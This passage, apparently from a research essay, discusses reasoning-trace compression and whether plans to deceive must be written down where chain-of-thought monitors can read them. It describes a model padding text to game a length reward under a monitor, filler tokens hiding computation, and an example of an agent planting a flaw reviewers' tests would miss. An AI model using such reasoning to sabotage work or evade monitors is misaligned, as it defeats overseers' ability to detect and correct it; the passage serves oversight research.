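Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, tried a different approach with newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which can write a long reasoning trace before their solution. They make two copies of a model. The teacher sees the problem x and part of a reasoning trace z₁ to z_m, and the student sees only the problem. The student writes a response y, and training changes the student's weights to minimize

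Σ_t KL( student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | x, z₁ … z_k, y_<t) ), with k = ⌊αm⌋.

Here y_<t is what the student has written so far, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The student learns to continue as if it had read the first k tokens of the trace. With α = 0.5 the student's input omits half of the trace, and with α = 1 it omits all of it.

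The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on new problems like those in training, averaged over three runs. The graph coloring problems used three or four colors.

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | Coloring accuracy | Coloring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trace | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| Original model, with trace | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Student, α = 1 | 92% | About 290 | 12% | 70 |

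On graph coloring, students with α between 0.3 and 0.7 scored 4 to 5 points higher than the original model with its trace, and wrote half to two-thirds as many tokens. The method failed only when the entire trace was removed. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that graph coloring can't be fully internalized this way and that the student still needs some written steps.

The two tasks seem to differ as the bakery and exam timetable examples would lead us to expect, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the math student kept its essential steps in writing. On GSM8K, the student still wrote a solution of about 290 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for the arithmetic. On graph coloring, it wrote little more than the coloring itself, and did worse than the original model had done with 1,500 tokens and no reasoning trace. The GSM8K result therefore shows that training can remove the long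 deliberation before a solution, but not that it can remove the solution's steps.

Still, most of the text was deliberation. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and the original model wrote 2,300 tokens on average, which is almost 300 tokens per step even if every problem took eight. Few of those tokens can have carried out steps that the problem required.

Kalwar and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on shortened traces. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on familiar problems but did worse on unfamiliar ones, much like the small state-tracking models after internalization. The researchers suggest that students trained with their method generalize better because each student learns from responses it wrote itself.

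### Pressure to write less

Written reasoning is expensive, so developers have an incentive to shorten it even if they don't want to move it into the forward pass. A common approach is to use reinforcement learning that gives correct answers a higher reward when their reasoning is shorter.

Kalwar and colleagues point out that this kind of training depends on the model sometimes producing a short trace by itself, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. A length penalty should therefore first remove text the model didn't need, such as repetition and unnecessary checks. After that, it could start to work like stepwise internalization, but this is a conjecture, because stepwise internalization was sensitive to the order and pace of removal, and a length penalty controls neither.

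Even perfect training couldn't shorten the written reasoning below a minimum length. If a task requires a chain of D dependent steps that can't be merged, and one pass can do d of them, the model needs at least D/d passes. For a chain of 300 steps at 3 steps per pass, that is 100 passes. A model that had written 30,000 tokens could in principle cut them by more than 99% and still solve the task. It might need more than the minimum, because a single token can carry only a small amount of information to the next pass. For tasks with short chains, such as the bakery problem, the minimum may be zero written steps.

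The remaining text could also be much harder to follow. A hundred unexplained intermediate results in a row would meet the minimum as well as a clear explanation would.

Models may also find other ways to satisfy the penalty. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one response. They rewarded it for answering the second question correctly and for keeping its reasoning about that question short relative to the rest. They wanted to see whether the model would hide some of that reasoning in its text about the first question. Once they added a monitor, the model instead padded its reasoning about the first question, which improved the ratio without moving any computation. Removing the padded text did not reduce the model's accuracy on the second question.

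Sheffield and colleagues note that even aggressive length penalties leave opaque serial depth unchanged. Pachocki wrote in his post about Astra that monitoring was getting worse. The reasons he had in mind that are unrelated to architecture could include length pressure or more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. We therefore can't tell from his remark whether models are moving serial reasoning out of the text or just writing less readable text.

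### Does a plan to deceive have to be written down?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can catch some dangerous behavior by reading a model's reasoning. They note that a model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or just because it tends to. That tendency can disappear with further training, so their argument for reliable monitoring depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning.

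The argument is that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer or sabotaging research, require planning ahead and avoiding detection. Planning needs working memory to store and reuse intermediate results. In a transformer, a long enough chain of planning therefore has to pass through written tokens, which people can understand by default.

Much of the evidence above fits this view. Accuracy on direct answers falls as problems take more steps, every model Greenblatt tested was near chance on four-hop questions, and accuracy on graph coloring collapsed without the reasoning trace. The view can also hold when training strongly favors shorter chains of thought, because training can remove repetition without removing the steps the task requires.

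The opposing view is that the architecture argument is right, but much dangerous reasoning may not be serial. The GSM8K traces suggest that most of the text in a reasoning trace isn't part of a necessary chain, and deciding to deceive may take very few steps. For example, an agent that wants to leave a flaw in a program might reason that the reviewer will only run the existing tests, that these tests never use an empty file, and that a flaw in handling empty files will therefore go unnoticed. This chain has two or three steps, and all the facts are in the model's context. When the facts were in the prompt, Opus 4.5 could follow three links perfectly without writing anything.

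The chain may be even shorter if training has already fixed the plan. A model that has learned to behave differently when nobody is checking only has to recognize that nobody is checking, without working out in each conversation why deception would be useful.

A longer scheme might not need written reasoning about deception either. An agent's actions, such as file edits and messages, stay in its context, so it can use them to track its progress. Each pass would then need to choose only the next move. But a reviewer could also check those actions, even if the written reasoning looked harmless.

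Korbak and colleagues make some of these points too. They write that some dangerous actions will not require much reasoning, and that fewer tasks will depend on written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally. They also warn that even when a model has to write out reasoning to do a task, the text may contain only the harmless part.

In reply to a comment on his post, Greenblatt says it isn't clear what kind of scheming multi-hop questions correspond to. He expects a misaligned model's best opportunities to come when the relevant information isn't in its context, but he expects the facts it needs to be much more closely related than an element and Tesla's age. His scores may therefore underestimate how well models could reason about deception in one forward pass. Baherwani and colleagues have shown, in a simple artificial setting, that filler tokens can help a model follow a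 hidden instruction without leaving a readable trace of the computation.

#### Evidence that would count against each side

Korbak and colleagues' case would be much weaker if a model trained to write very little could still carry out long plans that change in response to events. The graph coloring result suggests that it couldn't, but that result covers only one training method and two fairly small models. The number of hops that models can make along a chain of facts without writing has grown and may grow further, which is a warning sign. The case would also be weaker if researchers found that realistic sabotage can be split into short decisions, each of which a model can make in one pass.

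The opposing view would be weaker if models that handle two or three hops on quiz questions failed at equally short decisions in realistic sabotage tasks. It would also be weaker if models struggled to combine plans learned in training with new circumstances in a single pass. The models that couldn't combine two invented facts give a little evidence of this, though recognizing a situation and acting on a learned habit may be easier.

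Researchers also don't know how much of the misbehavior that monitors catch today is visible only because models tend to write it down. Korbak and colleagues say that existing examples don't show whether models do this out of habit or because they need to. To help tell the two apart, researchers could give agents tasks that reward sabotage, gradually increase a penalty on reasoning length, and record how often the sabotage succeeds and how often a monitor detects it from the text. If the sabotage kept working after the incriminating text disappeared, the model had been writing it out of habit. If the sabotage started to fail at that point, the model probably needed the text.
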